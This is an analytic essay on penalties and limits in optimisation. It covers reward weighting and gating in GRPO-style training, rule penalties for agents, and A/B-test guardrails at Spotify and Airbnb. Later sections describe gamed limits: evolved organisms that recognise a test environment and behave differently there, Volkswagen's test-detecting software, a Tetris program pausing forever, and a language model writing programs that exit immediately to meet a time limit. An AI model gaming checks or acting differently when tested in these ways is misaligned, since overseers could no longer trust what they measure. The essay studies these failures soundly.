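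This is weak evidence against adaptive multipliers in general. The limit set a minimum for brevity but none for correctness, the objective that needed protecting. The retest also dropped the goal of staying close to the original model, which may explain much of the earlier success. Li and colleagues did try adding to the plain sum a penalty for moving away from the original model. A coefficient of 0.01 didn't prevent the collapse and a coefficient of 1 prevented learning, but they tried no values in between. On two Llama models with a brevity reward, the adaptive multiplier kept accuracy above 60%, about the same as with gating.

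### A lower weight or a gate?

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use a stronger model to compare gating with lower weights, and their results are more favourable to lower weights. They also change the normalisation. Suppose one of two answers earns nothing and the other earns either one reward or two. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases, −0.71 and 0.71. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, so an answer that earns both rewards gets 1.41. It then applies the designer's weights and rescales the results across the whole batch of problems. A weight of 0.25 on brevity therefore still reduces brevity's influence in a group of wrong answers, as long as correctness varies elsewhere in the batch.

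The experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the model's results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students.

| Training | Length reward | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | weight 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% |
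| GRPO | weight 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% |
| GRPO | gated, weight 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | weight 1 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | weight 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| GDPO | gated, weight 1 | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GRPO, the lower weight is better than the gate. Both reach 53.3% accuracy, but gating leaves six times as many answers over the length limit. With GDPO, gating raises accuracy by 3 percentage points compared with the lower weight, but it also raises the share of over-length answers by 8.4 points.

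Liu and colleagues argue that lowering a reward's weight doesn't reliably change priorities when one reward is much easier than the other. They found that the share of over-length answers hardly changed until the length reward's weight fell to 0.25. Under GRPO, however, accuracy on AIME rose steadily from 50.2% to 53.3% as that weight fell from 1 to 0.25. Neither pattern is certain, because the changes are small and the paper doesn't report the spread between training runs for them. The weight had a more predictable effect once they gated the length reward. Under GRPO, lowering the gated weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily raised the over-length share from 29.2% to 51.2%, and raised accuracy from 53.3% to 56.8%.

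The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek-R1-7B could already solve more than half of the AIME problems, whereas Qwen3-4B started with about 5% of its answers correct under its tight cap. At that rate, at least two thirds of its groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and in those groups the weight has no effect under GRPO. A stronger model on easier problems produces fewer such groups. Separate normalisation alone is not enough, since Qwen3-4B collapsed to a pass@4 of 0.217 when Li and colleagues trained it with a similar method and equal weights.

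The gate causes the extra long answers. The model earns nothing for brevity when it gets a problem wrong, so it has the least incentive to be brief on the hardest problems. With gated GDPO, 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit on AIME, compared with 1.4% on MATH, an easier set. This may suit a designer who wants the model to think longer about hard problems. But the gate is the wrong tool if every answer must fit a fixed budget, because it leaves the secondary objective unprotected whenever the model fails at the primary one.

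### When every answer is correct

Gating solves this problem when every answer in a group is wrong, but not when every answer is correct. Correct answers all receive the same primary reward, so the secondary reward alone determines their advantages. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CONCUR* using GDPO's separate normalisation. If all eight answers in a group are correct and one has a length score 0.01 lower than the rest, that answer's combined score is −2.47. If four answers are correct with full length scores and four are wrong, each wrong answer gets −1.87. A correct answer that is slightly too long in the first group is therefore penalised more than a wrong answer in the second.

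The length reward in these experiments is close to a conditional penalty. It stays at its maximum up to a reference length, then falls quadratically to zero at twice that length. Normalisation then scales even a tiny difference in this reward up to full size.

Leng and colleagues trained a Qwen3-4B model on mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing together, and found that dropping all the gated rewards raised its mathematics score by 7.9 points but lowered its writing score by 5.3. Their alternative makes the smallest adjustment to each gated reward's normalised scores that ensures an answer with a higher primary score never gets a lower secondary one. The default version also gives equal secondary scores to all answers with a perfect primary score. Across three models, it did better on average than seven existing methods and than dropping the gated rewards. In mathematics, where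 an answer is either right or wrong, it protects correctness but removes any incentive to prefer a short correct answer to a long one, which was most of the length reward's purpose.

### Penalties for bad actions

The signal that teaches a model to guess can also teach it useful behaviour, such as following rules. *RLVP* concerns agents that act on someone's behalf, for instance by phoning a bank. Such an agent should not call outside business hours or skip a required identity check, even if that would complete the task. A program checks each action against fixed rules and penalises any action that breaks one. When every attempt in a group fails at the task, the reward for success is zero for all of them, so the agent learns nothing from it. But some attempts usually break more rules than others, so the agent can still learn from the penalties.

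One test used TerminalBench, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands into a real computer system and can do damage, for example by deleting files. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each figure is the mean of five training runs.

| | Reward for success only | With penalties for harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 12.2% | 9.7% |
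| Productive actions per episode | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by more than 80%, and this was not because the agent stopped acting. The difference in success is well within the variation between runs, but success was very low in both arms, so the test provides little evidence about whether such a penalty would hinder an agent that could do the tasks. Simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service provide some. Agents usually succeeded at these, and the full training recipe brought the share of episodes without violations close to 100% while keeping success high.

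Group comparison also helps to explain the inaction trap, in which an agent trained on the penalty alone gives up on its task. If every attempt fails, the attempt that did the least has usually broken the fewest rules, so it gets the highest advantage. The bare guess in the brevity experiments is similar, since it is the easiest way to satisfy the secondary measure. *RLVP* therefore recommends penalising specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid a penalty for unproductive steps by taking no steps at all. It also normalises the penalty separately from the reward for success, so that neither outweighs the other.

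A penalty can discourage a bad action without teaching the agent what to do instead. In another simulated task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file, or the write would silently fail. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its instructions stated the rule. A bonus for reading it had no effect, because training can only reinforce actions the agent sometimes takes. After a single demonstration, the agent learned to succeed on every new example.

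### A penalty that works as a weighted sum

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use fixed multipliers to protect what a language model already knows. Their program, MO-IKE, updates a fact without retraining the model, by choosing example statements to put in its prompt. The model should then give the new fact, give it again when someone rewords the question, and leave neighbouring facts alone. GRPO trains only the part of the program that chooses the examples. The reward is

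edit succeeds − λ₁ × rewording fails − λ₂ × neighbouring fact changes

where each item is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The last term acts as an ordinary bonus for every neighbouring fact that survives, although the paper describes it as penalising degradation and the penalty is zero when both checks pass. Let s be 1 if the neighbouring fact survives and 0 if it changes. The term is then −λ₂(1 − s), which equals λ₂s − λ₂. The constant −λ₂ is the same for every prompt and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, leaving only the bonus λ₂s. Raising the survival rate from 90% to 91% therefore increases the reward as much as raising it from 40% to 41%. A one-sided penalty would add no further reward above an agreed level, such as 60%.

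In effect, MO-IKE sets its limit at perfect retention, and a hinge whose limit is the best possible value is the same as a weighted sum. The penalties in *RLVP* also have this form, since an agent can't commit fewer than zero violations. This does no harm in *RLVP*, because the designer wants no violations. In knowledge editing, however, examples that protect old facts can make the model less likely to adopt the new one, so a designer might well prefer to accept less than perfect retention.

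The table shows what each penalty contributed on Llama-3.2-3B. DR-IKE is an earlier program that trained for successful edits alone.

| Training | Edit succeeds | Reworded question succeeds | Neighbouring fact survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR-IKE | 85.0% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| MO-IKE, no penalties | 91.3% | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| Rewording penalty only | 92.0% | 79.0% | 52.0% |
| Retention penalty only | 86.0% | 71.0% | 57.7% |
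| Both penalties | 92.0% | 79.0% | 57.7% |

Two thirds of MO-IKE's 23-point improvement in retention over DR-IKE appeared before it used any penalty. That part of the improvement probably came from other changes, such as letting the program choose among all types of example rather than only those that protect old facts. The retention penalty added 7.7 points. With 300 test edits, each retention figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so the penalty probably helped, but the size of its effect is uncertain.

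The retention penalty alone seems to have made edits less successful, and adding the rewording penalty reversed this. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that more penalties make the rewards within a group of answers more varied, which gives GRPO more to learn from. A simpler explanation is that the rewording penalty also encourages successful edits, since a model that answers a reworded question with the new fact will usually answer the original question with it too.

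## Records from practice: guardrail metrics and gamed limits

Technology companies face the delivery scheduler's problem when one team improves its own part of a product but makes the rest worse. They usually try out a change in an *A/B test*, in which one random group of users gets the change (the treatment group) and another keeps the old version (the control group). A team's *success metrics* are the measures it hopes to improve, and its *guardrail metrics* are secondary measures that the change must not worsen.

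### Spotify's rule for launching a change

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe the rule used at Spotify, the music-streaming company. It recommends launching a change only under four conditions:

- At least one success metric is significantly better in the treatment group, meaning by more than chance would plausibly explain.
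- Every guardrail metric is significantly better than a set margin below its level in the control group.
- No metric is significantly worse than in the control group.
- The experiment passes quality checks, such as whether the two groups have the intended relative sizes.

In one example, a team wants people to play more music. It tracks podcast listening as the guardrail, in case the extra music replaces podcasts, and also checks that the app doesn't crash for more users.

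The margin in the second condition, called the *non-inferiority margin*, is a tolerance, and the control group is the baseline. A team can't easily distort this baseline, and a holiday or a network failure affects both groups alike.

Spotify's *Lesson 1*, part of its training material, gives an example in which purchases per visitor fall by 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.7% to +0.3%. If the margin is 1%, the guardrail passes, because the bottom of the interval is above −1%. With the same measured fall but a quarter as many users, the interval would be about twice as wide, from −1.2% to +0.8%, and the guardrail would fail.

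A simpler *inferiority test* blocks a change only if there is significant evidence of harm. It would pass both experiments, so a team could get a harmful change through by collecting too little data to detect the harm. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* still recommends this test for beginners because it is better than having no guardrails, and reports that almost all teams move on to non-inferiority tests within a year.

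The third condition makes the tolerance narrower than it looks. If the interval ran from −0.8% to −0.2%, it would be within the margin but entirely below zero, and Spotify's platform would recommend against launching. With enough users, even a fall of 0.05% could be distinguished from zero. The margin therefore mainly allows for uncertainty. The delivery scheduler uses up its whole tolerance whenever that raises its score, but a Spotify team can't knowingly do the same without going against the recommendation.

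Losses too small to detect in one experiment can still add up, because each new experiment's control group already has the changes launched before it. According to Spotify's *Beyond Winning*, teams ran 520 experiments on the app's home screen in one year. If 60 of them led to launches that each lowered podcast listening by an undetected 0.1%, listening would end the year about 6% lower. To detect that drop, the company would have to keep some users on the old version all year.

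### Why more guardrails need more data

A change at Spotify has to pass every guardrail, so adding one makes the company more likely to reject a good change but no more likely to launch a harmful one. Suppose a change harms nothing, and each guardrail test has an 80% chance of confirming this (the test's *power*). If the tests are independent, the chance that ten of them all pass is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

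Schultzberg and colleagues correct for this by raising the power of every test. If β is the acceptable chance of rejecting a good change and G is the number of guardrails, each test needs a power of

1 − β/(G + 1)

where the extra 1 is for the success metrics. In the standard approximation, the number of users a guardrail test needs is proportional to

(z₁ + z₂)² / margin²

where z₁ depends on the significance level (1.64 for a one-sided test at 5%) and z₂ on the power (0.84 for 80%). The table applies both formulas with β = 20%.

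| Guardrails | Chance that all pass with 80% power each | Power needed per test | Users needed, compared with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90.0% | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 33% | 96.7% | 2.0 times |
| 10 | 11% | 98.2% | 2.3 times |
| 20 | 1% | 99.0% | 2.6 times |

A company with limited traffic can more easily check many guardrails with loose margins than a single guardrail with a tight margin. Halving a margin requires four times as many users, whereas going from one guardrail to 20 requires less than twice as many.

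### Airbnb's threshold and the role of review

Airbnb, the accommodation-booking company, refers doubtful changes to people. InfoQ's *Airbnb* describes the system, drawing on an account by Tatiana Xifara, a data scientist at the company. It has three guardrails:

- The impact guardrail flags a change if a metric falls by more than an escalation threshold, t.
- The power guardrail requires the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measured effect, to be below a set fraction of t, such as 0.8t.
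- For especially sensitive metrics, such as revenue, a third guardrail flags any statistically significant fall, however small.

If the standard error is just under 0.8t and errors follow a normal distribution, Airbnb's impact guardrail flags about 11% of harmless changes on each metric, half of the changes that truly lower the metric by t, and 89% of those that lower it by 2t. Spotify's non-inferiority test is much stricter about changes that worsen a guardrail by exactly the margin. At a 5% significance level, it passes only one in 20 of them. Airbnb can also set a higher t for experiments that cover fewer users, so that these don't take much longer than the rest. This makes sense if the feature will only ever reach a few people, but it gives weaker protection if the company later launches it to everyone.

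Airbnb's guardrail system flags about 25 experiments a month, and reviewers eventually stop about five of them. These figures don't give the share of all experiments that are flagged, or separate false alarms from real losses that reviewers decided to accept.

A penalty in a reward function applies throughout the search, so it can steer an optimiser away from a harmful plan before anyone carries it out, whereas a guardrail review takes place after a team has built a change and tried it on real users. Airbnb also has a faster system for serious faults, which gives near-real-time results for an experiment's first 24 hours (Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*).

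A review also leaves open the exchange rate between the primary and secondary objectives, which a penalty's multiplier fixes in advance. According to Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?*, a team may reasonably accept a worse guardrail if the success metric has improved enough. Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, suggests asking how large the decline is, whether it will last, and whether the guardrail has a causal link to what users value or is only a proxy. Reviewers can also look beyond the listed measures, so a person who asked how the delivery scheduler had become faster without more late parcels might discover the speeding.

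This flexibility has two drawbacks. People can review 25 experiments a month but not the millions of steps in a training run, and they can talk themselves into accepting a loss. Rydberg warns that a team will always find a way to explain away a decline if it waits for the results before deciding what counts as one.

Rydberg attributes the 42% in the article's title to guardrails detecting declines, but the figure also includes changes that simply failed to improve their target metric. Guardrails therefore probably stopped a smaller share. The figure also doesn't show how many of the changes would have launched without guardrails, since a team might have dropped a useless change anyway.

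### Stopping instead of succeeding

An optimiser can often avoid a penalty by doing nothing. In 2013, a programmer published a program that learns to play old Nintendo games from a short recording of a person playing. The program finds numbers in the game's memory that rose during the recording. It then tries many sequences of button presses in a simulated console and keeps those that raise these numbers most.

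In Tetris, a player packs falling pieces into complete lines and loses when the pile reaches the top of the screen. The program packed them badly and never completed a line, perhaps because merely placing a piece earned it a few points. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it paused the game and left it paused. The programmer discovered this by watching the program play. Nobody had written a penalty for losing, but losing would presumably have lowered the numbers the program was trying to raise.

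In Bubble Bobble, the same program paused for about a thousand frames when its last life was in danger, trying random continuations until it found a good one. It then resumed and quickly killed three monsters. A ban on pausing would have prevented this useful pause as well as the endless one in Tetris. A small penalty for each paused second might have worked better, provided that the total eventually outweighed the loss from the game ending.

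A time penalty can cause problems of its own. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* summarises a Chinese report on a game in which computer-controlled wolves chase sheep. A wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 0.1 points for every second it took, and lost 1 point for running into a rock, which killed it. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and were running into rocks instead.

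A wolf that can't hunt scores best by hitting a rock immediately. Suppose a chase lasts 20 seconds and succeeds with probability p. Its expected total is 10p − 2, while hitting a rock immediately gives −1, so chasing is better only if p is above 10%. One of the designers blamed too little training, and the wolves did learn to catch sheep after more of it. But the penalties made learning harder, because a wolf that dies at once gets no practice. If hitting a rock had lost the wolf 3 points, a 20-second chase with no chance of success would still have scored better than dying.

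*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general result of this kind for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works. The agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are never positive, because death is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step. A conditional penalty is never positive, so an agent with no other reward can't do better than to end its episode immediately. Adding a constant to every step's reward can reverse this preference, but doesn't change how the agent ranks episodes of equal length.

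Ending an episode can also be too harsh a punishment. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could trigger an emergency stop when a learner needed correcting. If the stop counted as the end of the episode, the learner lost everything it could have earned afterwards. It learned to avoid interventions, which should indicate competence, but its success at the task collapsed, even in a run where the stop carried no penalty. The recommended fix still ends the episode at the stop but lets the learner's value estimates account for what could have come next. In another case from 2026, a language model met a limit on running time by writing programs that exited immediately.

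### Crowding at the threshold

Since 2004, hospitals in England have had a target for the share of emergency patients they admit, transfer or discharge within four hours of arrival. The government first set the target at 98% and lowered it to 95% in 2010. Hospitals' own records show that they responded to the target, with departures peaking sharply in the last few minutes before the four-hour limit and then dropping suddenly.

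For each patient, the target works like a fixed penalty. A stay of 3 hours 59 minutes is a success, while stays of 4 hours 1 minute and nine hours count equally as failures. The target therefore gives staff a strong reason to hurry a patient who is close to the deadline and none to hurry one who has passed it. A hinge penalty on every minute beyond four hours would give them a reason to hurry both.

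With a hinge penalty, departures would probably still bunch just before the deadline, just as the delivery scheduler stops exactly at its limit. The peak in the chart could consist of patients who would otherwise have waited five hours, which is the delay the target is meant to prevent. It could also include patients whom staff moved to a ward unnecessarily to meet the deadline. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as whether patients who leave just before the deadline return or die more often than similar patients who leave earlier.

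### Altering the measurement

Volkswagen kept its diesel cars within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, during tests but let them far exceed it on the road. Manufacturers have to certify that their cars meet federal emission standards before selling them in the United States, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The official test runs a car on rollers through a published pattern of driving.

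According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the people behind the scheme realised they couldn't design a diesel engine that met a stricter emissions limit and still attracted enough American buyers. Engineers therefore wrote software that recognised the test pattern and switched the car into a mode that met the standard. In normal driving, the software cut back the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

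Around 2012, some of the cars developed hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the test mode was straining the exhaust system. By 2014 they had improved the software's ability to recognise a test, partly by using the angle of the steering wheel, so that cars would spend less time in that mode. In penalty terms, the emission limit had a high shadow price, and the company found it cheaper to refine the cheating than to meet the limit on the road.

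Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) and colleagues at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment, under a contract with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Regulators spent more than a year asking for an explanation before the company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software. The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States.

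A larger fine for failing the test would have made no difference, because the cars passed it. The chance of being caught in ordinary use mattered more, and the later settlement requires Volkswagen to run road tests with the same type of portable equipment.

Simulated organisms have evolved a similar trick that no engineer intended. ChinAI recounts an experiment by Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who wanted to stop digital organisms from reproducing ever faster. After each mutation, the program measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. This is a one-sided limit with the parent's rate as the baseline and no tolerance. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there.

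When Ofria discovered this, he randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so some of them passed by luck. If each test covers one occasion, an organism that performs such a task half the time would pass half its tests and still get half the benefit elsewhere. Requiring it to pass five independent tests would cut its chance of passing to about 3%, so repeating a random test can defeat this strategy when running it once can't.

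Spotify has identified a way its teams could distort one of its measures, the share of experiments that are conclusive enough to inform a decision. *Beyond Winning* reports that this share is about 64% across the company. A team could raise its share by declaring interest only in larger effects. Doubling the smallest effect that an experiment must be able to detect cuts the required number of users to a quarter, so an imprecise experiment would then count as conclusive. Widening the margin on a guardrail would have the same effect. Spotify doesn't report that any team has done this, but it proposes guardrails for the measure itself, including the precision of estimates and the number of completed experiments.

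### Moving harm outside the measure

The English waiting-time target also gave hospitals a reason to delay starting the clock. In the target's early years, some patients reportedly waited in ambulances outside emergency departments until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. These patients waited just as long, but their time in the ambulance did not count. Ambulance services' records could show this delay because they include the vehicle's arrival time, whereas the hospital's own records began only when the patient came in.

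Harm can move in this way even if nobody intends it. Rydberg describes three patterns that recur at Spotify:

- People use one part of the app more, but they take the time from another part and become less satisfied overall.
- A change helps the average user and makes the app worse for a particular group.
- A change does well while it is new, and the benefit disappears within weeks.

A guardrail misses these losses if it covers the wrong part of the app, group of users or period. Spotify therefore requires every experiment to track some company-wide guardrails, such as app stability, and others for the part of the app that the team is changing. A team can't leave out a required guardrail to make its own change look better.

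### Why the records give no rates

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens. Only discovered cases are recorded. Volkswagen's software was in cars from the 2009 model year onwards, and outside researchers didn't measure its effects until about five years later. A better-hidden device might never have been found. The cases that people retell are also unusual. The wolf became famous because Chinese internet users saw their own exhaustion from work in it, and few people would have shared the story if the wolf had learned to hunt.

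The number of limits that somebody could have gamed is just as uncertain, because hardly anyone reports a limit that worked. Two of the three cars in the West Virginia study turned out to have illegal software, but that doesn't mean two thirds of diesel cars did. Spotify's and Airbnb's records are more systematic because they also cover experiments that went well, but the companies can't use their guardrails to count the harmful changes that passed all of them.

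We also cannot tell from these cases whether a gamed limit was better than no limit. Emission standards may have made other manufacturers' cars much cleaner while Volkswagen was cheating, and the four-hour target may have shortened many long waits while staff were rushing some patients out. To find out, we would need a comparison with similar cars or hospitals that had no such limit.

To estimate how often people game limits, an investigator would need to check random cases with a measure that the optimiser doesn't know about or can't influence. A regulator could pick car models at random and test them on ordinary roads. A company could pick some of its past launches at random, withdraw each one for a random group of users, and compare the groups on measures that were not guardrails at the time.
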